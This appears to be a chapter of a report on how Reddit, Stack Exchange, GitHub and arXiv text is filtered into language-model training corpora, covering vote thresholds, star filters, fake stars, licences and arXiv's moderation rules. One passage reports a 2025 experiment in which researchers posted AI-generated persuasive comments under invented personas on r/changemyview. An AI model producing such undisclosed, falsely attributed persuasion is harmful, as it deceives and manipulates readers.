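Weak posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange mostly stay up, unlike weak sentences on Wikipedia, which editors can delete. Readers' votes determine how prominent each post is, and some developers have used those votes to choose which posts to train on, much as OpenAI used them to choose links. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to gardening. Its largest site by far is Stack Overflow, for programmers.

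### What gets into a corpus

Soldaini and colleagues built the Reddit part of Dolma from posts and comments in the Pushshift archive, dated December 2005 to March 2023. They dropped comments with fewer than three net upvotes. They explained that low scores are more common deep in a thread and in emotionally charged arguments, and that WebText had also used votes, but they did not argue that votes measure accuracy.

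They also dropped opening posts shorter than 400 characters and comments shorter than 500, or roughly 85 words. The comment limit would exclude a correct one-line answer with a thousand votes but could admit a long, mistaken one with three. Other filters removed posts that authors or moderators had deleted, posts marked as adult content, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits.

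That left 377 million documents, averaging about 190 words. They total 89 billion tokens by one of the paper's counts and 80 billion by another. Either way, Reddit makes up only about 3% of Dolma but has roughly twenty times as much text as the corpus's Wikipedia and Wikibooks data.

A Reddit thread branches, so developers have to decide how to turn it into plain text. Soldaini and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on three layouts: whole threads, partial threads arranged as dialogues, and single posts or comments with no context. The single posts and comments gave the best results, possibly because the other layouts added artificial formatting. However, this layout puts a false comment and the reply correcting it in separate documents, and if the correction is under 500 characters, it is removed and only the false comment remains.

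The two main Stack Exchange collections treat votes differently. Gao and colleagues kept up to three answers per question for the Pile, each with at least three upvotes. Kandpal and colleagues describe no minimum score for the Common Pile. They put each question in a single document with all its answers and the comments on both. The answer the asker accepted comes first, and votes determine only the order of the others. The collection therefore includes poor answers, along with the comments that point out their errors.

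| Collection | What counts as a document | Vote rule | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldaini and colleagues, Reddit | One post or one comment | Comments need 3 votes | 377 million documents, 89 billion tokens |
| Gao and colleagues, Stack Exchange | A question and up to three answers | Answers need 3 upvotes | 15.6 million documents, about 12 billion tokens |
| Kandpal and colleagues, Stack Exchange | A whole thread with its comments | None | 31.0 million documents, about 22 billion tokens |

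The Common Pile's collection is also four years newer, which explains part of the difference in size. Its other filters kept about 93% of the threads. In Comma's training, an answer with no votes appeared as often as one with thousands.

Ettinger and colleagues scored web pages for Olmo 3 with a classifier trained partly on the same Reddit explanations as DCLM's classifier. These explanations come from the ELI5 dataset, which also covers r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, according to *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021). ELI5 replaces web addresses in the text with generic markers, which removes the addresses of any sources an answer cites.

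### Reddit posts rewritten as exam questions

Ettinger and colleagues used Reddit text in Olmo 3's mid-training, in the form of multiple-choice questions. They do not list Reddit among the sources for the main pretraining phase. To make the questions, they selected subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn posts and comments into questions with answers. This produced 370 million items, of which they used 101 million. Those items came to 5.9 billion tokens and made up 5.9% of the mid-training mixture, compared with 3% for questions generated from Wikipedia.

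*FlexOlmo* (2025), which describes a model assembled from separately trained expert modules, explains a very similar process in more detail. It is probably an earlier version of the same one. The developers went through these steps:

1. They joined each Reddit post to its highest-scoring direct reply and ignored all the other comments.
2. They removed deleted and adult content, posts with images or video, duplicates, and posts from accounts that were probably bots.
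3. They adapted questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, into search queries, and kept the 151 subreddits that came up most often in the results.
4. They gave each remaining text to GPT-4o mini with instructions to write only academic questions and not to refer to the original text. Longer texts went through several times, in different question formats.

The vote rule here keeps only the highest-scoring comment on each post, which makes it stricter than a three-vote threshold in a busy thread but weaker in a quiet one, where that comment may be the only reply.

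Suppose someone writes, "I've repaired watches for twenty years, and when one suddenly runs fast, my first guess is always that it's magnetised." The rewritten version might ask which of four things most often makes a mechanical watch run fast, and give magnetism as the answer. This keeps the claim but loses the author's wording, experience and uncertainty. It also makes the claim slightly stronger by turning a first guess into the most common cause.

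The same process could turn a false claim into the answer to an exam question, and *FlexOlmo* does not describe any step that checks the answers. GPT-4o mini may avoid or correct some obvious errors, but it may also introduce new ones. An argument or a personal story would probably lose even more than the watch example, because the instructions ask for academic content only.

A single post can produce several items, so its main claim may appear in several wordings. Ettinger and colleagues used about 27% of their items in the mid-training mixture. If a post produced four items, an average of 1.1 would have been included.

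Rewriting the posts seems to help the models. When the *FlexOlmo* developers continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of web text and Reddit data, it scored 0.66 on MMLU with the rewritten posts and 0.62 with the originals. In a short trial for Olmo 3, replacing half the web text with the Reddit questions raised the MMLU score by 3 points. But the developers modelled the question formats on MMLU's and chose the subreddits using its test questions. Some of the improvement probably comes from practice at that kind of test, so these results are weak evidence that the models learned more of what Reddit users had written.

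Other developers can reuse the rewritten text without collecting anything from Reddit. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, trained models at NVIDIA on a version of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture that gave more weight to structured subjects such as mathematics and code. This may have reduced the share of Reddit questions in the mixture.

### Safeguards on the two sites

Stack Exchange restricts who can vote. Users earn reputation points when others upvote their posts, and have traditionally needed 15 points to vote a post up and 125 to vote one down. New users therefore have to contribute something that others value before they can affect scores. The software also looks for suspicious patterns, such as one user repeatedly voting for another, and reverses those votes.

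Almost anyone with a Reddit account can vote. The site's rules forbid vote manipulation, such as voting from several accounts or organising a group to vote, and the company tries to detect it. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and can remove posts, but they cannot see who voted for what. Some moderators check claims much more carefully than others. Those of r/AskHistorians delete answers that are too thin or poorly supported, while many other subreddits have no rule about accuracy.

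The sites also differ on AI-generated text. Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of its release, because many looked plausible but were wrong. Enforcing the ban has been difficult. In June 2023 many moderators went on strike after the company restricted their power to remove posts they suspected were AI-generated. Reddit has mostly let individual subreddits set their own rules.

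Stack Exchange posts, like Wikipedia articles, have an open licence, CC BY-SA, that lets anyone republish them with credit, so outsiders can check what is in a dataset. The licence also helped when the data became harder to get. Stack Exchange stopped uploading its data to the Internet Archive in July 2024 and now offers logged-in users a separate download for each site. Kandpal and colleagues found that these downloads lacked many questions that were still on the sites, and that closed sites had no download. They used copies that volunteers had uploaded in December 2024 and filled the gaps from the last official release. Reddit posts have no comparable licence, and developers now usually need an agreement with Reddit.

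### What votes measure

Votes can be a poor guide to accuracy even where the voters are knowledgeable. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Mengsu Chen, Felix Fischer and colleagues examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing security-related code and judged 644 of them insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Even among answers by highly reputable users, 34% were insecure.

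Age may explain some of this. Older answers have had more time to collect votes, and advice that was acceptable when written can become unsafe later. Security is also unusually hard for voters to judge, because insecure code often works for the person who copies it. Voters are probably better at judging whether an answer solves their problem. Still, a three-vote minimum would not have filtered out the typical insecure answer in this study.

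Early votes also influence later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using about 101,000 comments on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit. They gave randomly chosen comments a single upvote as soon as they appeared. These comments were 32% more likely than those in the control group to get an upvote from the next reader, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. When the researchers added a downvote instead, other users tended to cancel it out.

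The votes were random, so this is good evidence that part of a comment's score is unrelated to its content. This matters most near a low threshold such as Dolma's. A comment can reach that threshold with two votes besides its author's own, just as a link can in WebText. Raising the minimum would make manipulation harder but also exclude good comments from small subreddits, where few people vote.

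A 2025 controversy concerned more than 1,700 AI-generated comments that University of Zurich researchers had posted on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers did not tell participants that the comments were AI-generated, although the subreddit's rules required them to. Some comments were written under false identities, such as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual assault. Users awarded the accounts more than 100 deltas, the subreddit's mark for a comment that has changed someone's mind.

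The moderators said they learned of the experiment only after it had ended, when the researchers contacted them. The moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit condemned the experiment, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, so claims about exactly how persuasive the comments were deserve caution. But the basic facts show that invented personal testimony, posted over months, could win approval from readers in a closely moderated subreddit. Readers award deltas for persuasion, so the deltas could not have revealed which persuasive comments were false.

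None of these comments can be in Dolma or the data for *FlexOlmo*, because both use the Reddit archive that ends in March 2023. An old archive gives some protection against AI-generated posts, but it leaves out everything people have written since.

### Fewer new questions

Stack Overflow received roughly 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in the mid-2010s, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. The decline began before ChatGPT, and some users blame strict moderation that discouraged newcomers, but chatbots seem to have made it much faster. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. The paper estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity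 on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

A shrinking supply of new answers has only a small effect on how many training passes each one gets, because developers usually set a weight for the whole archive. Comma was trained on about 135 billion tokens from Stack Exchange, or six passes over 22.4 billion. If the archive grew for five more years at its average past rate, it would reach about 29 billion tokens, and the same weight would give 4.6 passes. If it stopped growing, the same weight would still give six. A new answer would therefore get at most about 30% more passes than if the site had kept growing, and no more if the developer fixed the number of passes instead of the weight.

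At the same time, new answers may become less likely to be included in training data. At 4,000 questions a month and the average thread length in the Common Pile, Stack Overflow would add only about 35 million tokens a year, less than 0.2% of the existing collection. Developers have little reason to download a new copy for so little text, and if they keep using an old one, they won't train models on the new answers. Fewer visitors also means fewer votes. Under a rule like the one Gao and colleagues used, a good new answer could wait years for its third upvote, and a few dishonest votes would make up a larger share of the total.

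A new answer is likely to matter most on subjects the archive does not cover. Stack Overflow has thousands of old threads about sorting a list in Python, so another would change very little. A programming library released this year might have only two or three threads, so one answer could supply much of the public discussion of a particular error. The code and documentation, usually on GitHub, would probably still supply far more text about the library.

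## GitHub repositories and star counts

Anyone with an account can publish on GitHub, the largest host of public software projects, without an editor's approval or other users' votes. GitHub calls each project a repository. Besides code, a repository usually has a README, a page of prose introducing the project, and often longer documentation. Users can open issues to discuss bugs and ideas, and pull requests to propose code changes that others can comment on. They can also star a repository, which is similar to liking a post on a social network.

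Code made up over half of the training mixture for MAI-Base-1, and most of that code came from GitHub. Most program code makes no claims about the world, but the prose that accompanies it can. A README might claim that one encryption method is safer than another, and an issue might blame a company for a security hole. An author who wants models to learn a fact or an argument therefore needs to know how model developers treat READMEs and issues.

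### From repository to training file

The Stack v2 is probably the best-documented large collection of code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the BigCode project, an open collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built it and trained three models on it. BigCode started from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and took the latest archived version of each GitHub repository's main branch as of September 2023. Like a Wikipedia dump, the collection therefore leaves out text that someone had already deleted or replaced.

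Lozhkov and colleagues then checked licences. GitHub's records listed none for 97% of the repositories, so they used a program to find licence files and apply each one to all the files under the same folder. They kept files with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, and files with no licence, even though publishing code without a licence gives others no general permission to reuse it. They excluded files with commercial licences or copyleft licences, which require people who share modified versions to use the same terms. They left out copyleft code because they were unsure how its programmers felt about AI training and there was relatively little of it to lose.

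Other developers apply different licence rules. Donaghy and colleagues used only permissively licensed files from The Stack v2 for OPEN-1B. Microsoft AI does not list a licence check among its filters for code. Licence detection can also be wrong about individual files, for example if someone has copied a file from a project with different terms. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) designed the corpus in *MixtureVitae* to minimise copyright risk. They took 12.6% of it from the first version of The Stack, but rated this code as slightly riskier than text with an explicit open licence because of such errors.

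Filters then remove files that nobody wrote by hand or that contain mostly data. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped files with more than 100,000 lines, files with long stretches of encoded data, and files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines. HTML files had to contain a reasonable amount of visible text. This rule and a later cap reduced HTML from 2,420 gigabytes to 99. They removed another 59,442 files, about 0.009% of those scanned, after a malware scan, and 22,066 at the request of 91 users and organisations.

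Deduplication matters even more for code than for web pages because programmers routinely copy whole projects to modify them. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenCoder* that nearly 75% of the files they collected from GitHub were exact copies of others. RedPajama's code pipeline removed nearly 70% of its raw data, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

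### Prose in repositories

Most READMEs are in Markdown, a simple format for headings, links and lists. Lozhkov and colleagues cut down HTML and Java but kept 81.4 million of 82.8 million Markdown files because they expected Markdown to contain a lot of documentation. At 244 gigabytes, Markdown was the largest of the 32 popular languages for which they give sizes, ahead of C++ at 211 gigabytes. It made up about an eighth of the text in those languages.

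The filter for plain text files was much stricter. It kept a text file only if the filename contained "requirement" or was one of a few standard names, such as "readme", "notes" or "todo". It would have removed an essay saved as essay.txt but probably kept the same essay saved in Markdown. The rule is a sensible way to remove data files, but it doesn't measure the quality of the prose.

The pipeline filtered issues by separate rules. It deleted issues with very short messages, removed comments by bots, and treated the number of participants as a sign of quality. It kept a conversation if at least two people took part, or if one person wrote a fairly short one. These rules removed roughly half of the material. The pipeline also replaced usernames with numbers, so a model trained on the result cannot easily distinguish comments by the project's lead programmer from those by a passer-by.

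Lozhkov and colleagues included only pull requests that had been approved or merged, meaning that someone responsible for the project had accepted the change. This is the nearest thing to editorial review in the corpus, although the reviewer was judging the code rather than any claims in the discussion. To increase variety, they also sampled a smaller share of pull requests from busy projects, which reduces the largest projects' share of the data. An eligible pull request had an 80% chance of being kept if it was the only one in its repository, compared with 10% in a repository with 1,000.

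Microsoft AI divides its GitHub data into files (1.26 trillion tokens), commits (4.5 trillion) and pull requests (1.19 trillion). A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. During training, the model gets the old version of the changed files as context but learns to predict only the changes. For pull requests, it also learns to predict the title, description, linked issues, reviews and comments. Issues that never led to a pull request do not seem to be in any of the three datasets.

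| Kind of prose | StarCoder2 | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|
| READMEs and other Markdown | Nearly all files | Probably included, except in very large repositories |
| Comments inside code | Kept with the file | Kept with the file |
| Issues | 11.1 billion tokens, mostly from threads with several participants | Only issues linked to a pull request |
| Pull requests | 19.5 billion tokens, including code changes | Titles, descriptions, reviews and comments, along with code changes |
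| Manuals and documentation sites | 1.6 billion tokens | From web pages rather than GitHub |

The documentation in the last row also depends on popularity. Lozhkov and colleagues downloaded the manuals of the most popular software libraries, then added hand-picked documentation websites and 3,541 free programming books. A little-used library's manual would have been included only if it was in the library's repository.

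Some developers keep prose only if it is about programming. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to find code-related documents among GitHub's text files and kept 178 gigabytes of them. Even a well-written essay on tax policy would probably be excluded. Microsoft AI rejects any file over 30,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 English words, and drops non-programming files from repositories with very large token counts. The second rule probably removes some long manuals and collections of articles that people store on GitHub.

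Comments within code are harder to separate, and developers mostly leave them in place. Huang and colleagues deleted the copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of files because the notices were repetitive and irrelevant to programming. Developers can also use comments to judge the code around them. For *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tried dropping files in which comments made up less than 1% or more than 80% of the text. This slightly improved most results on programming tests, and they used the filter for their final model.

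### Do stars matter?

Many programmers treat stars as a sign of quality. In a survey reported in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 73% of developers said they considered a project's stars before using or contributing to it. Early builders of code corpora also used stars to choose repositories. Gao and colleagues did this for the Pile, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) describes PolyCoder, a model trained on repositories with at least 50 stars.

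Ben Allal and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript files, changing one filter at a time. Contrary to their expectations, the model trained only on files from repositories with at least five stars did worse than the baseline on every benchmark they used. When models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, the share of problems solved at least once fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. When models had to fill in a missing line of code exactly, the success rate fell from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61% to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python.

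Repetition of a smaller dataset probably explains only a small part of the filtered model's drop in performance. The filter cut the data from 268 gigabytes to 83, while both models trained on 118 billion tokens. Ben Allal and colleagues point out that the filtered model fell behind early in training, before a shortage of data should have mattered much. A rough calculation supports them. If a token of code is about three bytes, the filtered model made about four passes over its data and the baseline about 1.3. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes are worth nearly as much as the same amount of fresh text.

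Huang and colleagues repeated the test with models of 1.5 billion parameters and also got worse results with a star filter. They think the filter makes the data less diverse. That seems plausible, since popular repositories probably contain many frameworks and tools but relatively few of the small scripts and exercises that resemble benchmark problems.

Both experiments used small models and tested them on writing code, so they provide little evidence about whether popular repositories have more accurate READMEs. They are good evidence against a strict star filter for code, but they don't show that stars are uninformative, and a developer could still use stars as one signal among several.

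Later pipelines mostly use stars for narrower purposes:

| Model or corpus | How developers use stars |
|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | To select repositories |
| PolyCoder (2022) | To select repositories, with a minimum of 50 |
| SantaCoder (2023) | Tested a minimum of five and rejected it |
| StarCoder2 (2024) | To help choose which near-identical file to keep |
| OpenCoder (2024) | To help choose which copy to keep, after also testing a star filter |
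| Step 3.5 Flash (2026) | To select repositories for pull requests, issues and commits, with a minimum above 10 |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | Unknown, because the repository quality metric is undisclosed |

When a pipeline uses stars only to choose which duplicate to keep, they affect only which version of a text is included. The versions may differ only slightly, but Lozhkov and colleagues treated files as duplicates at a similarity of 0.7, so the differences could sometimes be substantial. No pipeline in the table is known to repeat a file more often because its repository has more stars.

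*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open model, is an exception to the move away from star filters. The model's developers took pull requests, issues and commits only from repositories with more than 10 stars. They didn't apply this threshold to ordinary code, which they filtered with a relaxed version of OpenCoder's rules because strict filtering removed too much and no filtering left too much noise. A model can therefore learn from a repository's code but not from the discussions about it if the repository has too few stars.

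Filtering by star count can exclude most GitHub projects. *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) reports that fewer than 5% of Java repositories had at least 10 stars. The paper used that cut-off to keep its database manageable, but acknowledges that stars are a poor guide to quality. The cut-off probably excludes less than 95% of the text, because popular repositories tend to be larger. In the SantaCoder data, repositories with five or more stars held about a third of the Java code.

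### Suspected fake stars

Some people sell GitHub stars in batches, trade them or give gifts for them, although GitHub forbids all of this. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measured the practice using public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024.

The StarScout program looked for two patterns. In the first, an account starred one repository, did almost nothing else and then went quiet. In the second, groups of accounts repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods, a pattern Facebook had used to detect fake likes. An ordinary new user could match the first pattern, so StarScout counted only repositories with at least 50 suspicious stars. A further step was meant to separate repositories that had run a fake-star campaign from popular ones that fake accounts had starred as camouflage.

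StarScout identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns. The suspected fake stars make up about 2% of the 326 million stars in the records, but average over 300 per repository. The activity rose sharply in 2024. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories that tricked people into downloading malware. The rest mainly promoted AI or blockchain projects, software tools, and tutorials or demonstrations.

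The detector seems reasonably good. It found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other investigators had already confirmed. Deletion rates among the repositories and accounts it flagged were as high as 90%, up to 16 times the rate for randomly chosen ones. GitHub's own enforcement probably explains much of this, although owners can also delete their repositories. Some of the suspected fake stars may still be genuine, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

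Fake stars attracted some real attention to repositories for less than two months, then became a liability. This is evidence about human users, and the study did not test any effect on language models.

A low star threshold would not have kept these repositories out of a corpus. Every campaign StarScout counted had at least 50 suspected fake stars, enough to meet the minimum for PolyCoder or *Step 3.5 Flash*. Other defences would still apply, including malware scans, duplicate removal and GitHub's deletions. But as with Wikipedia dumps, a deletion can come too late if an archive such as Software Heritage has already copied the repository. The Stack v2 dates from before the 2024 surge, so newer collections are probably more exposed.

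### Quality tiers and the weight of repository prose

Many developers now judge the quality of individual files. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes scoring GitHub files with a small model trained on a language model's ratings, much as FineWeb-Edu's developers scored web pages. Its developers dropped only about the lowest-scoring 10%, leaving roughly a trillion tokens. In their comparison, models trained on data filtered this way did better on benchmarks than those trained on data filtered with minimal rules.

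Microsoft AI sorts individual files, commits and pull requests by quality and also rates whole repositories. It uses these ratings to place each repository in one of three tiers, which determine whether the repository's web files stay in the mid-training data. The company does not say what goes into the ratings, so they could include star counts.

Anyone can publish on GitHub, but whether a file enters a training corpus depends heavily on the model developer's rules. For example, an author might put an essay about city planning in a new repository, as a Markdown file with no licence and no stars. StarCoder2's rules would probably have let it in. The largest StarCoder2 model made about 4.5 passes over its data, so the essay would have appeared in training about that many times on average. OPEN-1B's licence rule would have excluded it, and a classifier like the one for OpenCoder would probably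 have rejected it as unrelated to code. Whether it entered MAI-Base-1's corpus would have depended on an unpublished score.

Even a permissively licensed file was unlikely to be included in OPEN-1B's training data. Donaghy and colleagues used 27.4 million code files, while StarCoder2's full training set had 528 million in 32 popular languages alone. A random file from that larger set had at most about a one-in-twenty chance of being in OPEN-1B's data. At 0.89 passes over the data, that is about 0.05 expected exposures.

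Code can also have a large sampling weight while the prose within it has a small one. Files were only about 17% of the 7.4 trillion tokens of code available for MAI-Base-1. If an eighth of the tokens in those files were Markdown, as in StarCoder2's popular languages, and Microsoft AI sampled all its code evenly, Markdown would have supplied about 1.2% of the mixture, compared with 54.6% for code as a whole. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the company does not publish separate weights for files, commits and pull requests. Prose in pull requests would add to the total, while the rule against non-programming files in very large repositories would reduce it.

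If a README got the average rate for MAI-Base-1's code, each token would have appeared 2.22 times in training, about four times the rate for general web text. A clear explanation of a new programming tool could benefit from this repetition, since it belongs in a repository and developers want models to learn it. An essay on another subject is more likely to be filtered out of the training data.

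## arXiv preprints

arXiv is a server for preprints, research papers that authors share before peer review or without it, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Posting a paper there is harder than opening a GitHub repository but easier than publishing in a journal. arXiv grew out of an email list that string theorists used to circulate drafts. According to CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote the scripts that automated the list in summer 1991. arXiv now holds about three million papers, and in 2026 it left Cornell University to become an independent non-profit.

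Kandpal and colleagues say research papers appear in many training corpora because they expose models to technical terms, formal reasoning and the structure of long documents. arXiv is also unusually convenient because anyone can download its papers in bulk, and most come with their LaTeX source, the file the author typed. LaTeX represents a fraction as a command with a numerator and a denominator. A PDF mostly records where each symbol sits on the page, so a program has to infer the formula from the layout.

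### What processing keeps and removes

LaTeX source needs a lot of cleaning. Authors split papers across several files and define macros, which are their own abbreviations for longer commands. They also leave comments that don't appear in the finished paper, such as notes to co-authors or abandoned paragraphs.

For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues replaced the macros with the full commands and deleted the comments and the bibliography. They also deleted everything before the first section heading, which usually includes the title, the authors' names and the abstract, so a model trained on the result could learn a paper's argument without learning who wrote it.

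*ArXiv-to-Model* (Gupta, 2026) describes training a 1.36-billion-parameter model on arXiv papers. Gupta joined all the LaTeX files in each paper's archive, then removed figures, references and formatting commands but kept the equations. The filters dropped withdrawn papers, papers with under 2,000 characters of body text and papers outside a few chosen subjects. Other papers were lost accidentally, because the English-language check occasionally wrongly rejected dense mathematics or because the source files were too disordered to extract. Gupta found that these processing decisions affected the amount of usable text more than the supply of raw papers did.

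None of Gupta's filters checked whether a paper was correct. The closest one removed withdrawn papers, but it would miss an incorrect paper that was never withdrawn.

A model can also train more on some parts of a paper than on others. Gupta's first training stage concentrated on abstracts, introductions and conclusions, and later stages added the full papers. A claim in the introduction therefore probably appeared more often than one in the middle of a proof.

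Kandpal and colleagues converted the LaTeX source into something like a web page and extracted the text with Trafilatura. Such extractors often drop equations, so Comma's arXiv text may be missing some formulas.

### Several ways into a corpus

A paper that fails one of these conversions can still reach a corpus by another route.

| Route | What the corpus gets | What can keep a paper out |
|---|---|---|
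| LaTeX source | Full text, usually with equations | Missing source, a conversion error or the licence |
| PDF extraction | Full text, sometimes with damaged equations | A bad extraction or a quality filter |
| Abstract collection | The abstract only | Very little |
| Academic aggregator | Text from papers the aggregator has gathered | The aggregator's coverage or the licence |
| Web copies | Any page a crawler finds, such as a copy on the author's site | The filters for ordinary web pages |

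Kandpal and colleagues used the LaTeX source and abstracts of arXiv papers. They also used peS2o, a large collection of text extracted from open-access scientific PDFs, which can include arXiv papers. The PDF crawl for Olmo 3 could also have collected preprints already in the model's separate arXiv dataset.

Deduplication may fail to match the two copies. Kandpal and colleagues set a 90% threshold for shared 20-word sequences. Each differing word changes up to 20 sequences, so about 50 scattered differences in a 10,000-word paper are enough to make two copies count as separate documents. Equations extracted differently from the LaTeX and the PDF could easily account for that many differences. Comma was trained on each collection six times, so an openly licensed paper that remained in both would have appeared 12 times in its training.

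### The author's choice of licence

Authors choose a licence when they submit a paper. Some pick a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with credit, and some pick one that forbids commercial use or modified versions. Others give arXiv permission to distribute the paper but give readers no general right to reuse it.

Kandpal and colleagues accepted only licences that allow reuse for any purpose, which is the main reason they had full text for only about 12% of papers. They could use every abstract because arXiv releases abstracts into the public domain, whatever the paper's licence.

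A claim that appears only in the body of a paper would therefore be missing from most of Comma's arXiv data, while LLaMA's version would usually omit a claim made only in the abstract.

A paper's licence matters much less for corpora that don't require an open one, such as the Pile. Gao and colleagues converted LaTeX papers to Markdown for the Pile and discarded those that caused errors, which left 1.26 million. Commercial developers rarely say how they treat arXiv licences. An open licence can only increase the number of corpora that may use a paper, but it probably makes no difference for many models.

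### Who can post, and what

arXiv tightened its rules several times between October 2025 and October 2026, mostly in response to AI-generated submissions.

An author new to a subject area normally needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that area. Until 21 January 2026, an email address at a university or research institute was enough for automatic endorsement. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's page for mathematicians, says that an account may now get it only if its owner has an institutional address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes the astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, as saying the change is mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

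Endorsers vouch that the author belongs in the field. arXiv expects them to know the author or look at the paper, but not to read it closely or check its results.

A volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the subject then decides whether the paper is suitable. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that the next paper by an established author usually passes unless something raises a concern. New authors get a closer look, but most of the time the moderator glances at the title and abstract and sees no problem. Moderators put a smaller number of papers on hold for being in the wrong category, outside arXiv's scope or strange in some other way.

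arXiv moderators can also reject a paper for lacking originality or substance. Ulrike Hahn received such a rejection and argues in *Is AI killing scientific reform?* (2026) that other researchers should judge those qualities after a preprint appears. The objection has some force, since a moderator who has only skimmed a paper can't assess its originality well. But arXiv would lose much of its protection against junk if moderators could look only at the topic.

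arXiv's restriction on position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, is probably the most important one for someone who wants future models to learn an argument. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has accepted position papers and review articles in computer science only if they are shown to have already passed peer review. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month and that language models had made them easy to produce on demand. The rule does not cover other subjects, but an essay on AI policy would often belong in computer science.

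Feder reported in *Physics Today* that from 11 February 2026 arXiv also requires authors to submit papers in English or include a full English translation. arXiv decided on this rule because free translation software was available. Some of the new English text on arXiv is therefore likely to be machine-translated, which a developer trying to exclude AI-generated writing may not want.

### Suspensions and the monthly limit

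In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*, a July article in CERN Courier (2026), explains that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. arXiv uses a detection program to look for suspect papers and takes complaints from readers.

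The penalty seems to have become milder since the announcement. At first, arXiv said that after their suspension, authors would have to get every paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before submitting it to arXiv. By July, Sigurðsson said this condition applied in some cases and would typically end after three such papers.

The latest change, in effect since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific authors, but Gault (2026) reports that they did so at their own discretion.

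Rejected papers count towards the limit, and Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of published science now depends on how much time volunteers have. This holds back researchers who use AI to do good work faster. arXiv replies that a small proportion of authors submit many weak papers, which delays everyone else's by days or weeks.

Boboris gives the submission figures that led to the limit:

| Month | Submissions |
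|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between the last two dates, according to Avasthi. The limit did not stop the increase. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counted about 42,000 new papers in October. However, October is usually busier than September, and the limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, so one month's count is weak evidence of whether the limit is working.

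Rejections are less well documented. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers on hold had risen faster, but the article gives no figures for either. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or roughly one for every 4.5 papers. The tickets give some idea of the workload, but they don't measure rejections, and one difficult paper could produce several.

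### How low the barrier is

People often describe arXiv as a low-barrier place to publish. That depends on what one compares it with and on who is submitting.

| | Blog post | arXiv preprint | Refereed article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Anyone | Endorsed authors in the subjects arXiv covers | Anyone whose paper the editors and referees accept |
| Check beforehand | None | A moderator, who often looks only at the title and abstract | Usually two or more specialists who read the paper |
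| Usual delay | Minutes | Often overnight, but longer if a moderator holds the paper | Months |
| Afterwards | The author can edit or delete it | It stays on the record, and the author can add new versions | It stays on the record, and the journal can correct or retract it |

For a physicist with a history of accepted papers, most of the effort is in writing the paper, and posting it to arXiv takes little more than a form. Someone outside research would have to write in the form of a research article, find an endorser and satisfy a moderator, so publishing on a blog is far easier. A position paper in computer science must first pass peer review elsewhere, so getting it onto arXiv is at least as hard as getting it into a refereed venue.

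The lack of peer review may affect the wording of the training text less than expected. Sigurðsson says several studies have found that most papers don't change much in review, although he adds that a small change, such as inserting the word "no", can have large consequences. Journals probably differ from arXiv more in which papers they reject than in how much they change the text.

Whether a text stays online matters for training because developers keep making new copies. A blog post can disappear before the next crawl if its author stops paying for the site, but arXiv agrees to remove an announced paper only if the submitter had no right to license it. arXiv can mark a paper that breaks its rules as withdrawn, but a developer has to check for that mark, as Gupta did.

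### AI-written papers in training data

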